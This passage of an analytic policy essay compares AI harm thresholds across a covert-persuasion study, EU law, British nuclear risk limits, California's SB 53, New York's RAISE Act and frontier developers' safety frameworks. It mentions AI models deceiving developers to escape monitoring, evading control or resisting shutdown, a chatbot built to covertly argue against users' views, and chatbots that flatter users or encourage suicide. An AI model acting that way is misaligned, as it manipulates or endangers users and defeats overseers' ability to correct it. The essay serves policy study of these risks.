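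Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. In a preregistered experiment, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

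| | Shift in attitudes | Equivalent on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political debate. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) had already made the related point that a person must receive a message and then accept it to be persuaded. Experiments that assign people to a conversation guarantee that they receive the message, and so measure only whether they accept it.

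A shift of 1 point could still matter in a close vote. Suppose ten million people vote in a referendum, and Yes would win by 5,040,000 to 4,960,000. No would win instead if 40,001 people switched from Yes to No. If a covert chatbot reached every Yes voter and 1% of them switched, 50,400 votes would move to No, enough to change the result. At that rate, the chatbot would have to reach about four million Yes voters, or 79% of them, for No to win.

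Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla do not show that any of this would happen. They measured attitudes to one economic policy, and people may be less willing to change their party or candidate than their view on economic policy. Their chatbot also argued against whatever each participant believed. Used on the whole electorate, it would have moved 50,400 people from Yes to No and 49,600 from No to Yes, which would cut the Yes lead from 80,000 votes to 78,400. Someone trying to rig a referendum would have the chatbot argue for one side only, and opponents could use chatbots too.

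Even the 1-point figure is uncertain. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,053 people. A simple comparison between two such groups has a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations, more than twice the covert effect. Adjusting for participants' earlier views narrows the margin, but small effects remain hard to detect. A 1-point shift can decide a close referendum, yet most studies may be too small to detect it reliably. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a simple experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

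The other result is less reassuring than the researchers' conclusion suggests. At 21 points per conversation, a campaign could switch 40,001 votes by drawing about 190,000 Yes voters, less than 4% of that side, into one open debate each with a chatbot. This estimate assumes that the effect lasts until voting day and that people who agree to such a debate are as easy to persuade as people assigned to one in a study. Both assumptions are doubtful, but getting 190,000 people to talk is still a much smaller task than secretly reaching four million.

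These results suggest that the same model could fall into different tiers depending on how a provider defines them. Suppose one company's upper tier begins when a single conversation shifts opinion by 20 points, and another's begins when two months of ordinary use shift it by 5. The models in this experiment would exceed the first threshold and stay far below the second. The Code emphasizes influence that people cannot detect, which was the weaker kind here. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. By that standard, a test of open debate may not measure manipulation. Companies' safety policies also differ in how they treat manipulation.

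### A gap in the rules, or a category without limits

Sweden's National Board of Trade, in *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), argues that EU law still overlooks many harms to society. It focuses on lawful products whose effects build up through scale and repetition. It divides the risks into informational risks, which affect what reliable knowledge is available, cognitive risks, which affect how people interpret and judge information over the long term, and behavioural risks, which affect what people choose and do. A single slanted summary from a chatbot does a student little harm. But if most students get mostly slanted summaries from chatbots for ten years, they may become worse at weighing evidence, even though no company has broken the law and no student can show an injury.

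The Board wants the EU to recognise collective societal risks as a category, apply the existing ban on manipulation consistently and spell out how platforms should assess influence on behaviour. It does not ask for new legislation. It rejects the objection that regulating design choices would stifle innovation, arguing that medicines, food additives and financial products undergo risk assessment before they reach the market and that those industries continue to innovate.

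The gap is narrower than the Board suggests, because the AI Act's definition includes society as a whole and the Digital Services Act covers elections. But both laws single out very large actors. If fifty shopping assistants, each with two million European users and running on a small model, all steered customers towards products that pay commission, together they would influence up to 100 million people. Yet none would have 45 million users or a model with high-impact capabilities. The twenty banks that license the same faulty credit model are in a similar position.

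One objection to the new category is that it is vague. Smuha accepts that EU law does not define a "societal interest" and that rules based on one would need a clear boundary. Heidi Lund, who wrote the analysis, told the National Board of Trade in an interview that regulators rarely intervene partly because behavioural harm is hard to define. The Board also acknowledges that little evidence links these influences to measurable effects on trade.

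The category's limits are also unclear. The Board is concerned with design choices that foreseeably affect a whole population, and spellcheckers, news sites' front pages and map apps that send drivers through one village all involve such choices. Newspapers and school textbooks change what millions of people believe, and few Europeans would want an official to approve them in advance. An authority with the power to act against harm to "the information environment" could use that power against opinions the government dislikes. The comparison with medicines doesn't remove this worry, because a drug regulator can count how many patients recovered or died, but there is no agreed way to measure effects on public debate.

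These objections are strong against a general duty to prevent harm to society, but much weaker against a duty that specifies one interest and one measurement. Smuha points out that even the rule of law can be broken down into concrete elements, as existing indexes do. For elections, a regulator could ask any company whose assistant discusses politics with more than a million people to test during a campaign whether the assistant favours one side, and to publish the result. Spellcheckers and newspapers would be exempt. Regulators could add up the results across companies, which would show if fifty small assistants all leaned the same way.

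## Limits on deaths in nuclear and industrial safety

Deaths are easier to count than damage to an election, and regulators of nuclear and chemical plants have long set numerical limits on two kinds of risk. Individual risk is the yearly chance that a given person dies from a given source, such as a reactor. Societal risk is the yearly chance of a single event that kills at least a given number of people. A hazard can meet one limit and break the other. In the extreme case, a small yearly chance of killing everyone could meet the limit on individual risk but break the limit on societal risk.

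### The risk to one person

The British framework appears in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety. The framework sorts risks of death into three regions. The boundaries for a member of the public are as follows.

| Yearly risk of death | Region | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, except in rare cases |
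| Between the two limits | Tolerable | Keep reducing the risk until the cost is out of all proportion to the benefit |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Usually nothing more, unless a practicable measure is available |

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the same two figures for the UK nuclear industry, where they apply to each plant per year of operation. The upper limit for workers is ten times higher, at 1 in 1,000.

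The upper limit rests on the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. If a reactor exposed one neighbour to a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, cheaper electricity for a million households would not justify that risk. This reasoning resembles Scanlon's answer in the case of Jones and the football viewers, except that the limit applies to each person's risk beforehand rather than to the deaths that result.

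Below the upper limit, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means taking every safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose 2,000 people live near a chemical works, and each has a 1-in-20,000 chance of dying in an accident there each year. A new valve would halve that risk, preventing one expected death over twenty years. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, put the value of preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It also mentioned a suggestion that operators near the upper limit should spend up to ten times the benefit. On that basis, the operator could have to pay up to £16.5 million for the valve.

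The average risk can be low even when some people face a much higher one. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the British public each year, a risk within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords skipped simple safety checks and put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk.

The medical chatbot described earlier has the same problem. Its average user faces a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, which is tolerable if the developer has done everything reasonably practicable. But members of the badly served language minority face a risk of 1 in 2,500, four times the upper limit. The chatbot could therefore stay on the market only if an assessor applied the limit to the average user rather than the minority.

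Individual limits also don't account for how many people are at risk, and neither does Frick's test of each person's prospects. HSE recognises that small risks can add up to a total that society won't accept, but its numerical criterion for societal risk covers only deaths in a single event. It leaves out dispersed harm, which falls on many people in separate events, such as the chatbot's 100 deaths a year.

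### The risk of one large accident

Under the societal criterion, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. (California's and New York's AI laws also use the figure of 50 people, but without a yearly probability.) The criterion covers a major industrial activity as a whole, such as all the chemical plants that one company runs on one site. HSE based it on a political decision about one place rather than on a calculation of how bad it is for 50 people to die together. Ministers had judged the risk from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames just tolerable after improvements.

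Engineers can extend such a limit to other death tolls with a frequency-number line:

F(N) = C / Nᵃ

F(N) is the highest tolerable yearly chance of an accident that kills N or more people. C sets how strict the line is overall, and the exponent a sets how quickly the limit tightens as accidents get larger. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if a is 1, and a hundred times rarer if a is 2. For the line to pass through the British criterion, C must be 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01 when a is 1, and 50² × 1/5,000 = 0.5 when a is 2.

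| Deaths in one event | Limit with a = 1 | Expected deaths a year at that limit | Limit with a = 2 | Expected deaths a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 2 million | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1 in 200 million | 0.00005 |

With a = 1, the limit allows 0.01 expected deaths a year, however large the accident. With a = 2, it allows fewer expected deaths for larger accidents, so one expected death in a 1,000-death accident counts as much as 20 expected deaths in 50-death accidents. The HSE guidance for inspectors assumed that a is 1, while the Dutch criterion for hazardous sites uses 2.

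In the example of the AI-run dam, whether the risk of a mass-casualty flood is within the limit depends on the exponent a. Each person in the valley has a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million, which is broadly acceptable. The yearly chance of a flood that kills 10,000 people is 1 in a million, which is exactly at the limit if a = 1 but 200 times the limit if a = 2. Even the result for a = 1 is only an illustration, because HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid for flooding from a burst dam.

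The argument for a higher exponent is that a disaster does damage beyond the individual deaths. A town that loses half its people may lose its school, its employers and most of its social life. The HSE guidance also listed public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator as consequences that a count of deaths leaves out. The argument against is that someone who dies alongside 999 others loses no more than someone who dies alongside 49, so if each person counts for one, as Parfit held, their deaths should have equal weight. The guidance noted that recent research had questioned giving extra weight to large accidents and told inspectors to rely on expected deaths.

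It seems better to assess damage to a community separately than to build it into the exponent. The weight the exponent gives an accident depends only on the number of dead, so 1,000 deaths in a town of 2,000 people count the same as 1,000 deaths at an airport among travellers from forty countries.

The societal limit has also had less force than the word "intolerable" suggests. According to the guidance, HSE's policy was not to enforce risk reduction on societal grounds alone. Operators were to adopt low-cost or reasonably priced measures voluntarily, and larger improvements could wait until a plant reached the end of its life.

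### A hazard that could kill everyone

Suppose an AI system had a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing human extinction. Each person's yearly risk of dying this way would also be 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the British limit for the public. But with 8 billion people alive, expected deaths would be 80,000 a year. The British line with a = 1 would allow a yearly chance of 0.01 ÷ 8 billion, or 1.25 in a trillion. The system's risk would be 8 million times that limit.

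This calculation extends the line far beyond its intended range. HSE describes its criterion as directly applicable only to major industrial installations, and 8 billion deaths is 160 million times the 50 deaths it started from. No one could demonstrate that a new technology meets a limit of 1.25 in a trillion, because the chance of a mistake in the analysis, which Bostrom warned about, would be far larger.

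The figure is therefore useless as a standard, but the system would still be too dangerous if the limit were a million times looser. It would meet the limit only if a were about 0.16 or less. At 0.16, an accident that killed a thousand times as many people would need to be only three times rarer, which is hard to defend.

HSE would not have to accept such a system based on individual risk alone. It holds that society regards some hazards as unacceptable, "however small the likelihood", because their consequences are too extreme, but it does not specify how extreme the consequences must be.

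### Numerical limits for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues propose a way for developers of frontier models to use limits like these. A company or regulator would first define a risk threshold, the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. It would then model how an AI system could lead to that harm and work out which capabilities would push the risk over the threshold. Those capabilities would become capability thresholds, and the company would rely mainly on these to decide whether to train or release a model.

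Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people or more. Analysts estimate that 100 people a year seriously attempt such an attack, and that each has a 1-in-10-million chance of success without AI. A model that doubled their chances would add 100 × 1/10,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. The capability threshold would therefore be the ability to double an attacker's chances. If safeguards kept nine out of ten attackers from getting any help, the model could multiply the chances of the rest by eleven before it reached the limit.

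Companies do not yet work this way. They rely on capability thresholds, as described earlier, and Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that they apply those thresholds inconsistently. Some companies halt development or withhold a model when it reaches a threshold, while others add successively stronger safeguards. Companies also often leave out the safety margins that the EU's Code of Practice calls for.

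In the biological example, a margin protects against underestimating the number of attackers. If there are 1,000 attackers instead of the assumed 100, a model that doubles their chances adds ten times the permitted risk. A company with a tenfold margin would have acted as soon as the model raised an attacker's chances by 10%, which would have kept the added risk within the limit.

The main objection to numerical limits is that nobody can estimate these probabilities reliably. Few AI incidents provide data on large-scale harm, so estimates depend mostly on models and expert judgment. Koessler and colleagues accept this and add that a company facing a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. As one remedy, they suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, such as acquiring a weapon and releasing it.

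Nuclear regulators faced the same objection. HSE reported in its earlier document on the risks of nuclear power stations that many experts thought such risks too uncertain to quantify. It published limits anyway, but later described them as guidelines to interpret with common sense. British regulators may now rely on the numbers even less. In July 2026, ONR (2026), the UK's nuclear regulator, proposed replacing the "numerical targets" in its safety principles with "risk indicators". The final version is due in December 2026, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

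Some critics also think the British framework makes regulators too cautious. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) found that operators and regulators focus on reducing local risks and often neglect cost, delay and national priorities. This criticism concerns the duty to keep reducing tolerable risks more than the limits themselves. HSE (2025) said it did not intend to change the framework's principles. In March 2026, ministers told the UK Parliament that an independent panel would review how people interpret the framework.

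Koessler and colleagues respond to the objection about uncertainty by arguing that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, at least until estimates improve. Capability tests are more reliable than risk estimates, so a company can use the risk threshold to help choose a capability threshold and then test against that. Some uncertainty remains, because the capability threshold will be wrong if analysts miscount the attackers. But a company that sets a capability threshold without any estimate is still accepting some level of risk, and outsiders cannot tell how much. A regulator can at least dispute an explicit figure of 100 attackers. Estimates are becoming more common, and Ziosi and colleagues describe one method that researchers have applied to nine models of cyber risk.

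Agreeing on the limit itself may be harder. Regulators in many fields use the same limit of 1 in a million for the risk to an individual, but limits for large accidents vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. An AI company could choose a limit 100,000 times looser than a rival's and still cite a precedent. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the limit. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation, the federal regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, not the manufacturers.

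A regulator would also have to decide what each limit covers. If ten companies are each allowed to add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly attack, together they could add 1 in 10,000. The same problem arises within a company that sets separate limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often do not explain how to combine such risks, or whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable. American launch regulators once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total almost unchanged but made it explicit.

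## Mass-casualty thresholds in California and New York law

California and New York's laws on frontier models both define catastrophic risk in terms of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. This threshold is close to the British criterion for industrial accidents. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

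### The definition, part by part

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian text. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results. The first is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The second is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

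- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition.

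Deaths and serious injuries count equally towards the threshold of more than 50 people. An attack that seriously injures 51 people would therefore qualify even if nobody died, but one that kills 50 and injures nobody else would not. The laws count casualties and property damage separately, so an attack that causes 50 deaths and $900 million in damage would not qualify either. Neither law specifies how likely a "material" risk has to be, so one developer could treat a 1-in-10,000 chance of a deadly attack as material and another could dismiss it.

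The list of conduct excludes as much as the casualty threshold does. If the AI-run dam described earlier failed, it would kill 10,000 people in one incident, but the flood would probably not count even if a frontier model ran the dam. An engineer who floods a valley by mistake has not normally committed murder or assault, so the same mistake by a model is not on the list unless the model evaded someone's control.

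Both laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A model that repeats dangerous information from a chemistry textbook therefore does not pose a catastrophic risk under either law by doing so.

### What the threshold triggers

Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. The strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how they reduce that risk. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their assessment. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally,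 normally every three months.

Neither law prohibits releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk determines what a company must assess and disclose. A release can still be illegal if the company promised in its framework to withhold such a model, because both laws require large developers to follow their frameworks. When development stops therefore depends on the companies' policies, which define severe harm in their own ways.

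California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue.

### The higher figures in earlier bills

California's first attempt, SB 1047, defined "critical harms" as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, according to Inside Global Tech. It set no specific number of deaths, and its damage threshold was half the one in SB 53. The bill would also have barred developers from using a model commercially or publicly if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

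Two 2025 bills set a mass-casualty threshold of 100 people. One was an early draft of SB 53, which appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The other was the first version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment that replaced that version on 27 March 2026.

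| | RAISE Act, 2025 version | SB 53, July 2025 draft | Both final laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| How the harms must be connected | No single-incident rule | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "Single incident" |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Allowed, with published reasons | Allowed |

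California's drafters halved the number of victims required, which brings in smaller attacks. But they also removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which may exclude much larger harms that happen in several parts.

### What "single incident" does

Four invented cases show the effect of that change. In the first, a terrorist uses expert-level help from a frontier model to release nerve gas, and 51 people die. In the second, the terrorist attacks three cities in three weeks and kills 40 people in each. In the third, a model acting on its own defrauds six million people of $200 each, a total of $1.2 billion. In the fourth, a chatbot encourages suicide in separate conversations with 1,000 people, who take their own lives over the course of a year.

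| Case | RAISE Act, 2025 version | SB 53, July 2025 draft | Both final laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack, 51 deaths | Too few deaths | Too few deaths | Counts |
| Three attacks, 120 deaths | Counts | Counts | Doubtful |
| Six million frauds, $1.2 billion | Counts | Counts | Doubtful |
| 1,000 separate suicides | Arguable | Probably does not count | Does not count |

The second and third cases are doubtful because neither final law defines "incident". A court might treat three attacks by one person with one weapon as a single incident or as three incidents with 40 deaths each. This question would not have arisen under the July draft, since the attacks were plainly one scheme.

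The 1,000 suicides do not qualify, because they are not one incident and because encouraging someone to commit suicide is not on the list of conduct. Deleting the words "single incident" would not be enough to include them. New York's 2025 version came closest to covering them, because it had no single-incident rule and extended to any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. But a developer could still have argued that the users' own actions came between the model and the deaths. The state would then have had to show that the developer's activities were a substantial factor, that the outcome was reasonably foreseeable and that better safeguards could have prevented it.

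### Suicide among chatbot users

The fourth case is invented, but families are already suing OpenAI over individual deaths, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to them. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a US court over her daughter's suicide. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) describes her suit as the latest of several that accuse OpenAI of failing to address dangerous conversations with its chatbot. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that the mother blames the product's design. On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in San Francisco, over the death of a 15-year-old and alleged harm to users' mental health. By November, Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) described "mounting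 lawsuits", including one from a man who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him.

In lawsuits like these, a parent can sue over the death of one child without showing that 50 other people were harmed. The RAISE Act doesn't affect such claims, because its duties add to those in other laws, but it gives victims no new right to sue. A company can therefore still have to pay damages for a single death, even though these two laws don't require it to assess the risk of such deaths in advance.

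The total could be large without any single case revealing it. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot, and 1 in 1,000 of them shows signs of planning suicide in a given year. Suppose also that the chatbot's replies cause one additional death for every 1,000 people who show those signs. The chatbot would then cause 500 deaths a year, almost ten times the number in the legal definition.

A company can analyse conversations to estimate how many users show signs of being suicidal. But this is an estimate of people in danger, many of whom would be suicidal without the chatbot. To estimate how many additional deaths the chatbot causes, researchers would have to compare these users with similar people who did not use it, and a difference of 1 in 1,000 would be hard to detect.

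The chatbot may also save lives. If it persuaded 700 other people to get help, and they would otherwise have died, the net gain would be 200 lives. An assessor who looked only at that total would approve the product, which would be a mistake if the company could have prevented the 500 deaths without losing the 700 rescues, for instance by changing how the chatbot responds late in a long conversation. The assessor can't tell from the total whether such a change is possible.

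### Risks beforehand and reports afterwards

"Catastrophic risk" applies to what a model might do. Both laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents" that have already happened, and the threshold for some of these is far lower. A single death or bodily injury is enough if it results from a loss of control over a frontier model, or from someone stealing or tampering with the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works). Even if nobody is hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The remaining category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

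Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. If lives are in imminent danger, both states require them to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Earlier versions of SB 53 covered more near misses. The July draft would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. The final law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. This seems a poor place to narrow the law, because a report is most useful while there is still time to prevent the harm.

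Neither law defines "loss of control", so it is unclear whether a suicide could count as one. A lawyer for the family might argue that a chatbot has escaped its developer's control if it keeps encouraging a user to die despite instructions to refer such users to a helpline. If a regulator agreed, the developer would have to report even a single death. But the phrase more naturally describes a model that resists correction or shutdown, and a developer would probably read it that way.

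The EU AI Act's reporting rules cover smaller harms. One death, or one serious breach of fundamental rights, can qualify as a "serious incident" even if it involves no weapon, theft of model weights or loss of control. The suicide of one chatbot user could therefore qualify, as could a discriminatory decision that causes one family to lose its home.

The EU thus considers only large-scale effects when defining systemic risk in advance, but counts individual deaths when incidents are reported afterward. If separate conversations led to 500 deaths and providers reported each one, an authority could notice a pattern that no family could see. Under the American laws, an authority would receive no reports of these deaths unless it stretched the meaning of "loss of control".

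A chatbot company often won't learn that a user has died unless relatives contact it, and it may dispute that its product contributed. A count of reports from companies would therefore understate the harm, perhaps by a lot.

### The case for a high bar and the reply to it

The second *SB 53 (Wiener)* analysis (September 2025) by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the drafters' main reason for their narrow definition. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened experts who advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, here meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The committee argued that each kind of conduct on the list once required expert knowledge. A search engine can lead someone to articles about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine the information and guide that person through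 making one.

Cost and politics also shaped SB 53. According to its opening findings, the law is meant to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. The committee reports that lawmakers narrowed several definitions and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million to address opponents' concerns. Anthropic supported the bill, partly because it would turn practices that leading developers already followed into legal duties. Business groups still objected that the law should also cover powerful models from small developers and that $1 million was excessive for a paperwork error. They did not object to the number of deaths in the law's threshold.

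A defender of the thresholds could add that other laws deal with smaller harms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which focus on matters such as bias and discrimination. The case for acting in advance is also stronger for an engineered pandemic than for a single death, because the threat of lawsuits is a weaker safeguard when no company could afford to compensate the victims.

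The marginal-risk argument helps the drafters less than it seems to. If the test is whether AI creates dangers that earlier technologies did not, intimate conversation with a chatbot meets it, because a search engine doesn't talk to a lonely teenager every night for months, remember what was said and respond with affection. The committee's own analysis describes people forming close bonds with chatbots that flatter them to keep them engaged. It discusses these bonds as a route to political manipulation, but they could also make a chatbot's encouragement dangerous to someone considering suicide.

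Expected deaths do not settle which risk should come first. If a model adds a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people, expected deaths are 100 a year, fewer than the 500 suicides in the example. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, expected deaths are 1,000 a year. Nobody can estimate such a probability well enough to rule out either figure. This uncertainty is a good reason to make developers assess mass-casualty attacks, but it doesn't justify ignoring deaths that are more certain and easier to prevent.

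The high threshold is easier to defend for assessments than for reports. A developer could not assess in advance every way a general-purpose model might contribute to one person's death, but reporting a death it already knows about would take very little work. On California's incident form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. The state could add deaths linked to a chatbot's replies to the list of reportable incidents without changing the definition of catastrophic risk.

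Legislators can also address dispersed harm through separate laws, which avoids having to set a number of victims. A law on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, can specify what the product must do when one user mentions suicide. That mention is the threshold, so the duty applies before anyone has died. ZwillGen (2025) reports that states have been considering bills on companion chatbots and on AI in mental health treatment alongside those on frontier models. New York has enacted chatbot rules separately from the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

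This division of labour can work, but it can leave gaps. A rule for companion chatbots might not cover a general assistant that people use for companionship, or the medical chatbot described earlier. The frontier laws would not require anyone to assess the medical chatbot's 100 deaths a year either.

### Federal proposals to override the states

The federal government may replace both state laws. A White House executive order seeks to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. But there was still no comprehensive federal AI law in late October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

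In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. That ban would probably cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A state law on how chatbots must respond to suicidal users might survive, because it regulates a product's behaviour rather than a model's development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

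Senate negotiators have discussed a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, a power that neither state law provides (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill would also override state AI laws. If those included the chatbot rules, protection for suicidal users would depend on whether the federal duty of care covered harm to one person at a time.

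## Severe and catastrophic harm in the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The laws in California and New York let each company decide when a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds to make this decision, and they set the thresholds with very large harms in mind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind call these harms "severe", while Anthropic writes of "catastrophic" risk. The companies mean different things by these words, and OpenAI has two definitions.

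### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the conditions under which the company may develop and release its most capable models. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published a year later, uses much lower figures. Its definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

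Suppose a cyberattack locks the computers of 30 hospitals, kills 60 patients by delaying their treatment and causes $2 billion in damage. The attack exceeds both figures in the newer document. It is not severe under the older one, which would require at least 16 times as many deaths or 50 times as much damage.

OpenAI keeps both documents because they have different purposes. The newer one shows regulators how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, so it uses the law's figures. Announcing it on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks. That framework can go beyond what the law requires and applies regardless of how much computation went into training a model.

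SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, whereas OpenAI's newer document mentions only "fatalities". An attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would meet the law's threshold but not the document's. The difference is probably loose drafting, since OpenAI also writes that its term covers all catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them.

The newer document uses lower figures for harm, but its capability thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks are almost identical to those in the Preparedness Framework. Its top two tiers repeat the framework's two levels, High and Critical, nearly word for word. In both documents, a model crosses the lower biology threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Such help could lead to an attack that kills 60 people or 6,000, so testing a model for this ability cannot show which definition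 of harm an attack would meet. The newer document covers more kinds of risk, adding harmful manipulation and a broader category of loss of control.

### Five criteria for tracking a risk

The Preparedness Framework applies its thresholds only to "Tracked Categories", which are currently biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability becomes a Tracked Category only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. The right-hand column below is an interpretation.

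| Criterion | What it requires | What it tends to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm | Dangers that nobody can yet trace step by step |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Harms that depend on how millions of people use a model |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Damage to elections, rights or trust that has no death toll or price |
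| Net new | An outcome that existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce at that scale, at that cost or for that attacker | Harms that older software already causes on the same scale |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Slow harm that someone could still reverse |

The last criterion has much the same effect as the words "single incident" in the state laws. Suppose the medical chatbot described earlier stayed on the market for 20 years and killed 100 people a year. The 2,000 deaths would arguably count as "thousands", and OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require them to occur together. But the developer could correct the chatbot's advice at any time during those 20 years, so the harm as a whole would be neither instantaneous nor irremediable. Since the harm to each person who died would be both, the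 criterion makes sense only if it treats the harm to all the victims as one harm.

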